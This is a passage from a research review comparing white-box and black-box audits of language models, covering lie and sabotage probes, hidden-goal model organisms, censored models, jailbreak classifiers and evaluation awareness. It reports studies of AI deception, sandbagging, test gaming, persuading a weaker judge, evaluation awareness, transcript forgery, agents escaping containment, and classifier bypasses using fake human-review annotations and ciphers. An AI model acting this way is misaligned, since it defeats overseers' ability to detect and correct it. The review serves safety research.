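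But the traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a subject, a model can lower its error by always favouring that subject. Mixing in even a small amount of unrelated text weakened the traces, and when half the training text was unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The 91% therefore applies to models trained on unusually narrow data, and Minder and colleagues warn against treating such models as stand-ins for real ones.

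The same problem may explain part of AuditBench's pattern. Its transcript models were trained on one ordinary conversation for every demonstration, while the researchers say the document models were first trained on documents about the behaviour. White-box tools helped on document models with SFT but not on transcript models, as one would expect if narrow training left readable traces. Scaffolded text completion also did best on document models, so narrow training probably makes both kinds of audit look better than they would on a model whose flaws arose during ordinary development.

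Other details of how researchers build a model organism also affect the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how well black-box audits of it succeeded. A strong black-box result may therefore partly reflect how often the model states its bias. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model. Missing a behaviour that a model rarely shows is weak evidence against an auditing tool. On those seven, fine-tuning a limited number of parameters was enough to tell each model from the original.

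AuditBench's models also had one reproducible flaw that nobody had planted, and it was found by reading text. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts, and it found that the target models often invented a user message after finishing their own reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from KTO models. A mistake in the training data had caused the flaw, and the researchers retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

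### Comparing two models by their replies

Evaluators can also compare replies to learn how an update has changed a model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models and compared two methods of describing the differences. In the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies and then summarised the recurring ones. The other method used a sparse autoencoder. The two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate on new prompts. The baseline's were more general, and a judge model usually confirmed a larger share of them against the replies they came from. For a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the baseline reported more use of tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

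Kempf and colleagues tested something different from Minder and colleagues, so the two findings are compatible even though they sound opposite. Their autoencoder used the activations of a separate model that read the replies, not those of the models under comparison, so both methods in their study needed only black-box access. Their study is evidence that an interpretability tool may add little when the only input is text, but it doesn't show that text is as informative as a model's own activations.

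One of their tests suggests that examining a model's replies is sometimes not enough. Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but neither revealed that another model assumed its user was female. They picked up side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and less detailed answers. When the researchers looked again, they found that the replies never stated the assumption explicitly and that few of the prompts could have brought it out. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Cywiński and colleagues' results on the same kind of model support that view. Using feature descriptions, an auditor guessed the gender correctly 85% of the time on ordinary prompts. But that auditor knew to look for gender, which an evaluator comparing two versions of a model would not know to do.

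### Censored models

Some released models conceal things that no safety researcher taught them to conceal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that refuse to answer questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

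The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. They ran their main comparison on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Three approaches worked most reliably:

- Text completion, in which the model continued a document that contrasted a censored AI's answer with that of an "Unbiased AI".
- Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt.
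- Fine-tuning on examples of general honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects.

The first two need only black-box access, while fine-tuning needs white-box access. Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model. Over ten replies to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned model revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of those facts, so they must already have been stored in the model.

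User sampling, which had ranked first in all three of Cywiński and colleagues' earlier settings, made these models less honest than plain questions did. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The larger one finished the user's message and then answered it, usually with the censored version. A technique's success on planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a real one. The interpretability tools also transferred poorly. Most of the sparse-autoencoder features the researchers examined only reflected the text the model was processing, and they found no evidence that the tool helped to recover hidden facts.

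Some of the successful methods may have weakened the models' ability to censor without making them more honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat improved the answers, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples. The choice of questions also mattered. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely. They expect that on questions the models always refused, removing the internal direction associated with refusal would have worked best, which requires access to the weights.

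The text-completion and 16-example methods also made three much larger models more truthful: DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size, even though the weights were public. Having the weights of a very large model may therefore add little to what a small team can do in practice.

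## Lie and sabotage detectors: reading activations compared with reading text

Lie detection allows unusually direct comparisons between white-box and black-box methods, because a probe and a text reader can score the same statements and actions. The results conflict. In a July 2026 contest, a language model that read transcripts clearly beat simple probes, but in October, larger probes beat text monitors at catching sabotage. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers trained the probes on and whether the text contained any evidence of the deception.

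### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the activations h from one layer of a model at a chosen token, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·h + b

To find w and b, researchers run the model on transcripts labelled y = 1 for a lie and y = −1 for an honest statement. They then minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when lies have high scores and honest statements have low ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on a 397-billion-parameter model. Each probe had only 4,097 adjustable numbers per layer, so running one takes almost no compute.

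A detector also needs a threshold above which a score counts as a lie. Suppose a probe's scores for honest casual conversation follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1% of honest replies. On programming tasks the spread is the same, but honest replies average 1.5 because the probe also responds to technical wording. Lies on these tasks average 3.5. The old threshold catches 88% of the lies about code and wrongly flags 20% of the honest replies. Raising it to 3.83 brings false alarms back to 1%, but the probe then catches only 37% of the lies.

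Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the programming example, AUROC is 0.92 whatever the threshold. Balanced accuracy, however, depends on the threshold. It is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest statements that the detector classifies correctly.

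Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that an error in setting the probe's threshold had inflated this well-known result. The original code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, but the probe judged each reply by its average token score. Correcting the error lowered the catch rate on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73%.

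### How a language model judges a transcript

A text judge is a language model that receives a transcript and a question about it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of asking the question. In one, the model was asked whether it had lied. In another, the transcript was presented as a conversation between a person and some other AI, and the model rated how likely that AI was to be lying, from 1 to 100. Asking about another AI worked better for models of every size, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character when asked about itself. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, while smaller models did little better than chance.

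A judge's accuracy depends on what it may read as well as how it is asked. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a judge that sees this reasoning can sometimes find the plan to lie in it. Cooney and colleagues tested such a judge, built on GPT-5.5 Pro, on models instructed to lie about trivia. They removed the instruction from the transcript but left the reasoning in. On four older models from Meta and Google that do not write separate reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52–0.60, while two kinds of probe scored 0.70–0.84. On all 28 other models in their results, the judge matched or beat both probes. Its task there was easy because nobody had told the models to keep their intentions out of the reasoning.

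### Where probes found more

Written reasoning can also be misleading. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied reasoning models that had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them on science and mathematics. A detector had to predict from a harmful request and the model's reasoning whether the reply would be safe. Some models noted in their reasoning that a request was illegal and then helped anyway.

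The table shows results for s1.1-7B on three sets of harmful requests. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of safe replies that a detector finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct.

| Detector | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |
| Small text classifier trained for the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
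| Classifiers made to recognise harmful text | 51–52 | 52 | 59 |

On a smaller set of 60 cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students in computer science. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. Based on interviews, they seemed to have picked up irrelevant cues from the examples, such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. It still had the best F1 score on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but on a measure that covers all thresholds, one of the harmful-text classifiers tied with it on one model (both scored 53) and beat it on the other (61 against 54). The task also favours activations because the text detectors read only the reasoning, whereas an evaluator who waits for the reply can read whether it is harmful. The experiment shows that activations contained information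 the text detectors could not get from the reasoning, which is useful for stopping a model early, but it does not show that text alone would leave the harmful replies undetected.

Reading a model's reply is not always enough to detect dishonesty. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor they tested, but linear probes on the models' activations detected them reliably. The researchers checked the probes on tasks with verifiable answers and also used them as steering vectors.

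If an automated judge counts a fake recipe as a success, the reported success rate makes the jailbreak look more dangerous than it is. The evidence of deception is in the text here, but only a reader with enough expertise to check the recipe could find it. The probe uses the model's own knowledge instead of the reader's.

### Adding activations to a text judge

An evaluator with the weights can also read the transcript, so what matters in practice is how much the activations add. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim call this gain the "black-to-white performance boost" in the title of their 2025 paper on deception probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues list that paper among the comparisons in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but they describe the overall results of direct comparisons as mixed.

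A contest called Aletheia's Quest gives a recent estimate of how much fuller access helps lie detectors. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, described the contest afterwards. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a detector could read the transcript, question the model and use a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the model's activations and output probabilities. Both tracks used the same two datasets, Iris and Notus. The table gives AUROC averaged over three model families.

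| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' three probes | 0.56–0.75 | 0.52–0.57 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' text judge easily beat their probes on Iris, but on Notus the judge and the probes all performed close to chance. The largest improvement came from changing how the same small judge was used. EleutherAI's method first had the judge answer the question from its own knowledge, without seeing the model's reply. The judge then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It made this decision twice, with the order of the options swapped to cancel any preference for the first one.

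White-box access added about 0.02 to the AUROC on each dataset and raised balanced accuracy, averaged over both datasets, from 0.83 to 0.89. Little of the gain can have come from a probe, because EleutherAI used its probe only on transcripts that involved tools and contained no checkable claims. For every transcript, EleutherAI also asked the model under test whether the reply had been honest and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which requires only grey-box access. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap between its two entries, roughly 0.97 and 0.95.

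The contest gave text judges one advantage, because most of the lies were factual claims they could check against their own knowledge. The method therefore partly detects false statements, including those that are mistakes rather than lies. EleutherAI expects it to work less well as models become more knowledgeable than their judges, and on long tasks where a model misleads by omission.

### Why probes fail on unfamiliar lies

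A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. Suppose one direction in a model's activations tracks lying and another tracks role-play. In the training data, all the lies come from role-play and all the honest replies come from ordinary conversation, so lies have the coordinates (1, 2) and honest replies (0, 0). A simple probe uses the difference between the groups, (1, 2), as its weights. In a new dataset, the honest replies come from role-play, at (0, 2), and the lies come from ordinary conversation, at (1, 0). The probe gives the honest replies a score of 4 and the lies a score of 1, so it rates the honest replies as more likely to be lies.

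All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested scored honest replies as significantly more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset unlike their training data. Cooney and colleagues used two probes. One, adapted from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on short true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other was trained on lies about which country a city is in. An evaluator who uses such a probe on a coding agent is assuming that deception in coding produces activations similar to those from the deception in the training data.

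Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. If so, a detector with a single set of weights could miss some forms entirely, even with perfect training labels.

The simplicity of linear probes is only part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues collected labelled lies and honest replies in 12 settings and fine-tuned language models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in training, but the AUROC was only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters worked well on models pretending to be bad at chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The researchers concluded that their detectors had learned the surface features of each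 setting. Some labels may also have been wrong, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

A general-purpose text judge has an advantage over probes because it was trained on a wide range of text and does not depend on a small set of labelled lies. It can also read a long series of actions and detect when a report contradicts an earlier result, whereas many probes read only a few tokens or average their scores over one reply.

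More varied training data does not always improve a probe. Cooney and colleagues retrained one of their probes on a broader collection of deceptive and honest examples, and its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models and fell sharply on others. Hollinsworth and colleagues had better results with far more data and larger probes.

### Sparse autoencoders

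A probe needs labelled examples of lies, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels. If one of those features reliably signalled deception, an evaluator could monitor it without collecting lies first. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a game in which lying helped them win, and models from every family lied. In the models whose features the researchers examined, features with automatic labels related to "deception" rarely activated during the strategic lies, possibly because such labels come from text that activates a feature. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore respond to stories about deceit and not to the model's own lying.

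This fits with the weak results that Kempf and colleagues and Casademunt and colleagues got from sparse autoencoders in other tasks.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles, which describe activations in words, to investigate why their probes had missed one model's lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that it is still hard to get reliable and general evidence about a model's beliefs from sparse autoencoders or activation oracles.

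### FAR.AI's case for white-box detectors

A text judge can also fail because of what it is or what it cannot see. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) built three models to illustrate this:

- One judged the safety of other models' transcripts accurately but approved its own when they gave help with biological weapons. It recognised its own transcripts without any label.
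- One cheated on a programming problem by writing code that fitted only the given test. It then added an argument that persuaded a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, to accept the code, even though the judge had a warning about this kind of cheating.
- One had the secret goal of using the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics, and convincingly denied it unless it received a password.

The first two examples describe a dilemma in which a judge as capable as the model it monitors may not be trustworthy, while a trustworthy judge may be too weak. A linear probe avoids this dilemma because it has no goals and cannot be persuaded by an argument, and because it uses the model's own representations, so it does not need to be as capable as the model.

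The third example is less convincing than it first appears. The denials don't reveal the goal, but anyone who compares the model's physics answers with its other answers could notice the repeated word. A hidden goal that never affected what a model wrote or did would do no harm. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations is a harder case, because an evaluator may never create those situations.

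FAR.AI's team also cites two auditing games in which black-box methods failed, but these games are weak support for probes. In the first, the losing team also lacked the training data that decided the game. In the second, the team had probes but did not trust their correct warning.

The team acknowledges weaknesses in its approach. A probe may extract the wrong feature, linear probes can find only what a model represents linearly, and a probe may generalise less well than a judge with broad world knowledge. A model might also learn to hide its deception from a probe. The team expects this to be harder than fooling a text judge during ordinary reinforcement learning, because training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs and because suppressing an existing representation tends to damage the model's abilities. It supports using both kinds of detector, since probes add little overhead.

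### Catching sabotage

Seven months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also work at FAR.AI, supplied some of the missing evidence. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing statements that contradicted something the model had already read. Their probes ranged from linear ones to a small neural network that could combine information from six layers and many tokens.

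The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a secret side task, such as attacking the system they were working in. After each action, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They recorded the probe's score with the answer filled in as "No", then as "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores to measure deception, so a false "No" should stand out from an honest one. Taking the difference removed some of the effect of the surrounding text, which shifts both scores.

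For comparison, language models read the same actions, without the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On the BashArena tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

Those small gaps in AUROC can hide larger differences in practice, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor that checks thousands of actions can tolerate very few false alarms. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe caught more sabotage than the text monitor on all three of the largest models, by 25 to 28 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B. Results kept improving as the training set grew, up to the full set. The design of the probe also mattered on one model, Kimi K3, where the larger probes reached 0.98 and the simple linear probe reached 0.89.

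The comparison has limits. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the honest actions in the test itself, which avoids the false alarms that occur when a threshold set on one kind of text is applied to another. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long sessions. An evaluator who did not know what misbehaviour to expect might choose a worse question. A text monitor that could read the agent's reasoning might also have done better. Several commercial models would probably have been stronger judges, but their providers blocked too many requests.

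The high scores suggest that the probes responded at least partly to what the agents did, and not only to the secret instructions the agents had read, which the text monitors could not see. The researchers counted an agent's actions before it began the side task as honest, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms on those actions.

### Hidden goals

The strongest argument for white-box detection is that it can distinguish two models that give the same answer when only one of them is lying. A text judge that sees only this answer must give both models the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 however capable it is. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which one of them did have. With the written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

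Earlier probe results in this setting were poor. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or underperforming at mathematics, and to deny them when asked. The models still discussed the behaviours in their reasoning. The two probes had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, compared with 0.82 for a judge that read the reasoning. The judge had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had kept only lies for which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

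The balanced accuracy of 0.52 also makes the first probe look worse than it was. Its AUROC was 0.75, which means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial about 75% of the time. But its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary instruction-following text, was in the wrong place. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would have raised balanced accuracy to about 0.68, which is still far too low for an evaluator to rely on.

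Cooney and colleagues also gave an unmodified model written instructions to keep a secret about the user's gender. The first probe still did no better than chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even when the model had not been fine-tuned. The second probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the same lie harder for it to detect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of these models and built an eighth. Their larger probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at mathematics. Its median, roughly 0.91, is therefore the right figure to compare with the earlier work's 0.75. The two studies also selected their test cases differently, so the larger probe may not account for all of the improvement.

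The evaluator might not need activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each hidden-goal model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This check had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. It can distinguish two models that give the same visible answer because the probabilities behind that answer differ. Access to output probabilities (grey-box access) was enough for most of these cases, though many commercial interfaces no longer provide it.

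Probes did help detect political falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on Casademunt and colleagues' questions about censored subjects and found an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But a text judge with the correct facts also worked here, since the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answers. The probe is most useful to an evaluator whose only available judges have the same false information as the censored model.

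The eighth hidden-goal model shows that a good probe can still make a dangerous model look safe. The model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. When it denied the goal to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. When it gave the same denial to a free user, the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal while talking to a free user. An evaluator who questioned it only as a free user would get a clean result despite having the weights and a well-tested probe.

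## Released systems: the access evaluators get and the failures found afterwards

### The model and the system around it

Most customers never use a model on its own. When someone types a message into a chatbot, the developer's software combines it with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), notes saved from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and anything the model's tools have fetched. The model replies to this combined text, and filters then check the exchange, so the user may see the reply or a refusal. An evaluator with the weights can study the model in any way they like. To predict what users will see, they also need the filters, and they need to know what the combined text looks like after two hundred turns or when it includes a stranger's web page.

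Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that try to detect and block jailbreaks of models such as Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that certain annotations, such as a false claim that human review had occurred, could bypass early versions of the classifiers entirely. An evaluator could have read every activation in Claude Opus 4 and retrained it at will without finding this flaw, because the flaw was in the classifier. White-box access to the whole system would include the classifier's weights, but an evaluator who receives "the model" may not get them.

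Testing the model and the classifier separately also doesn't show how often both fail on the same request. Suppose the model answers 30 of 100 disguised requests for help with a weapon, and the classifier misses 10 of the same 100. Anywhere from 0 to 10 requests could get through the whole system. The number would be about 3 if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, but a cipher that the model can decode and the classifier can't would push it towards 10. The government testers did use ciphers to evade the classifiers.

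Anthropic now offers one model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar, since the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for a tendency to deceive, which mostly depends on the weights. It would not work for misuse, because the share of dangerous biology questions that Mythos answers is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from Fable.

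### Testing the system as people use it

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the fullest argument for testing the finished system through its inputs and outputs. The same training data or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. An auditor therefore can't determine from either how a particular system behaves, but can attribute a reply to the system that produced it. The paper compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also being able to inspect every component.

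One of the paper's examples is a hiring program that sorts applicants into job categories, scores each group with a different algorithm and recommends those who score above a cut-off. An auditor who submits applications tests all these steps together, but one who studies a single scoring model could miss a bias that comes from the sorting or the cut-off. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process.

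The paper claims that black-box results are faithful to real use, and supports this by contrasting AI systems with human recruiters, who know they are being audited and can misreport their preferences. The contrast is weaker for recent language models, because they often recognise a test and some behave better during it. An auditor who queries the released product is testing the same software that ordinary users have, but the replies may differ from what those users get if the auditor's messages don't look like theirs.

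### What outside evaluators had to work with

CAISI and AISI had much more access to Anthropic's classifiers than a customer does. They received prototypes before release, versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and helpful-only variants. They also got the classifiers' scores, safeguard design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and detailed content policies. In this report's terms, that is black-box access with some grey-box and a lot of outside-the-box information. Anthropic does not list weights or activations among the resources it provided.

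An attacker could use text to exploit everything the testers found. They split harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces, and they built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked across many requests. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single weakness. Anthropic says the deeper access allowed more sophisticated discoveries, and that the documents let testers aim at promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". It also helped that the work had gone on for about a year, far longer than a typical pre-release evaluation, with daily contact during critical phases.

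Outside evaluators have also tested how models act in simulated situations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research when acting as a research assistant at an AI company. They also measured how well the models could distinguish such tests from real use. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported AISI's results on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attackers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the model's capabilities.

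### What developers found inside their models

The most important findings from model internals concern whether a model believes it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model whose unsafe behaviour rose to 8% under steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, reports that Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly shown a misalignment rate of 0%. The team sees this as a case of interpretability researchers repairing an evaluation that had stopped working.

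The same problem was harder to see in Claude Opus 4.6. The model said less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested. But Anthropic's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, warns that further internal and external analysis indicated the model could often tell evaluations from real use without mentioning it. Someone who only counted the model's remarks about being tested would have concluded that the tests had become more trustworthy.

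Part of this evidence came from a new tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild h from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for rebuilding h closely, so the description has to carry much of the information in h. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI auditors with the tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without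 access to that model's training data.

By November 2026 Anthropic was publishing such readings as statistics. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

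cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose awareness always prevented misbehaviour, and misbehaviour would otherwise have been equally common in every transcript. All the measured misbehaviour would then come from the other 57% of transcripts, and the true rate would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times as high. The correction could be far larger if the situations that most tempt a model are also the ones that look most like tests. For Sonnet 4.5 the measured rate was zero, and no multiplier turns zero into 8%.

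Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. Access to the activations helps little with the second problem if nobody creates the right context, as with the model that promoted Bird Labs only to business customers.

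More information about training has not always produced new findings either. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed and stopped running the check routinely. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been too insensitive to detect problems.

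### Bounty hunters and the developer's own testers

Developers also pay members of the public to attack their products. Anthropic's bug bounty rewards people who find serious jailbreaks, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed what all the participants together could find against its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and describes the company's confidence as "moderate". Anthropic has full access to its own system, yet it saw matching these outsiders as an open research problem.

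It reached the goal in October. The company compared a new automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

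This is the most direct comparison between a developer and outsiders, and it favours the developer. It is much weaker evidence about access, because Anthropic has not said whether its system used the classifiers' scores or gradients, or only their visible decisions. If it used only the decisions, the result shows the value of automation and computing power. A fair comparison would also have to rule out that the system had learned from the participants' jailbreaks. The same eight questions recur for each generation of classifier, so the 24 pairs amount to fewer than 24 independent tests.

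When a crowd of bounty participants finds a flaw the developer missed, the size of the crowd alone may explain it. If each person has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, a team of ten finds it about 10% of the time and a crowd of 300 finds it 95% of the time. Even if better access and more skill tripled each team member's chance, the team would find the flaw only 26% of the time.

The system may also have changed between the two tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to a correction two days later, the card had described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards. If an outsider reports a failure in September, the cause may be an update made after the June evaluation. Developers also sometimes fix a weakness, without announcing it, before anyone outside looks for it.

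CAISI and AISI found some of the classifiers' weaknesses after deployment, which is good evidence that testing before release had missed failures. But those testers had design documents and classifier scores that no customer has. The CYGNET test, in which human testers broke the system through a chat window, is still a clearer case, although it was an experiment with a research defence. Few public cases from commercial products allow a fair comparison between people with only the product and people with full access, because most lack a record of what the developer tried, an unchanged system, or similar time and labour on both sides.

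### An investigation without the model

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the investigation that followed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the contents of a message board. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

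The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched ways to forge, edit or delete them. METR found small, successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

Henry argues that the people who most needed to see inside the model never did. He points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. The absence of these words is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI looked inside the model, but the outside investigators clearly had no chance to.

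The same incident is also a reason to read what a model writes. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running at the time. This is the company's estimate of how its own product would have performed, made when it already knew the details of the failure. If the estimate is right, OpenAI missed a warning that a text monitor would have caught, even though it had full access to the model.

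### Anthropic's interpretability update of December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work in terms of interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on such tools. The team is focusing on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

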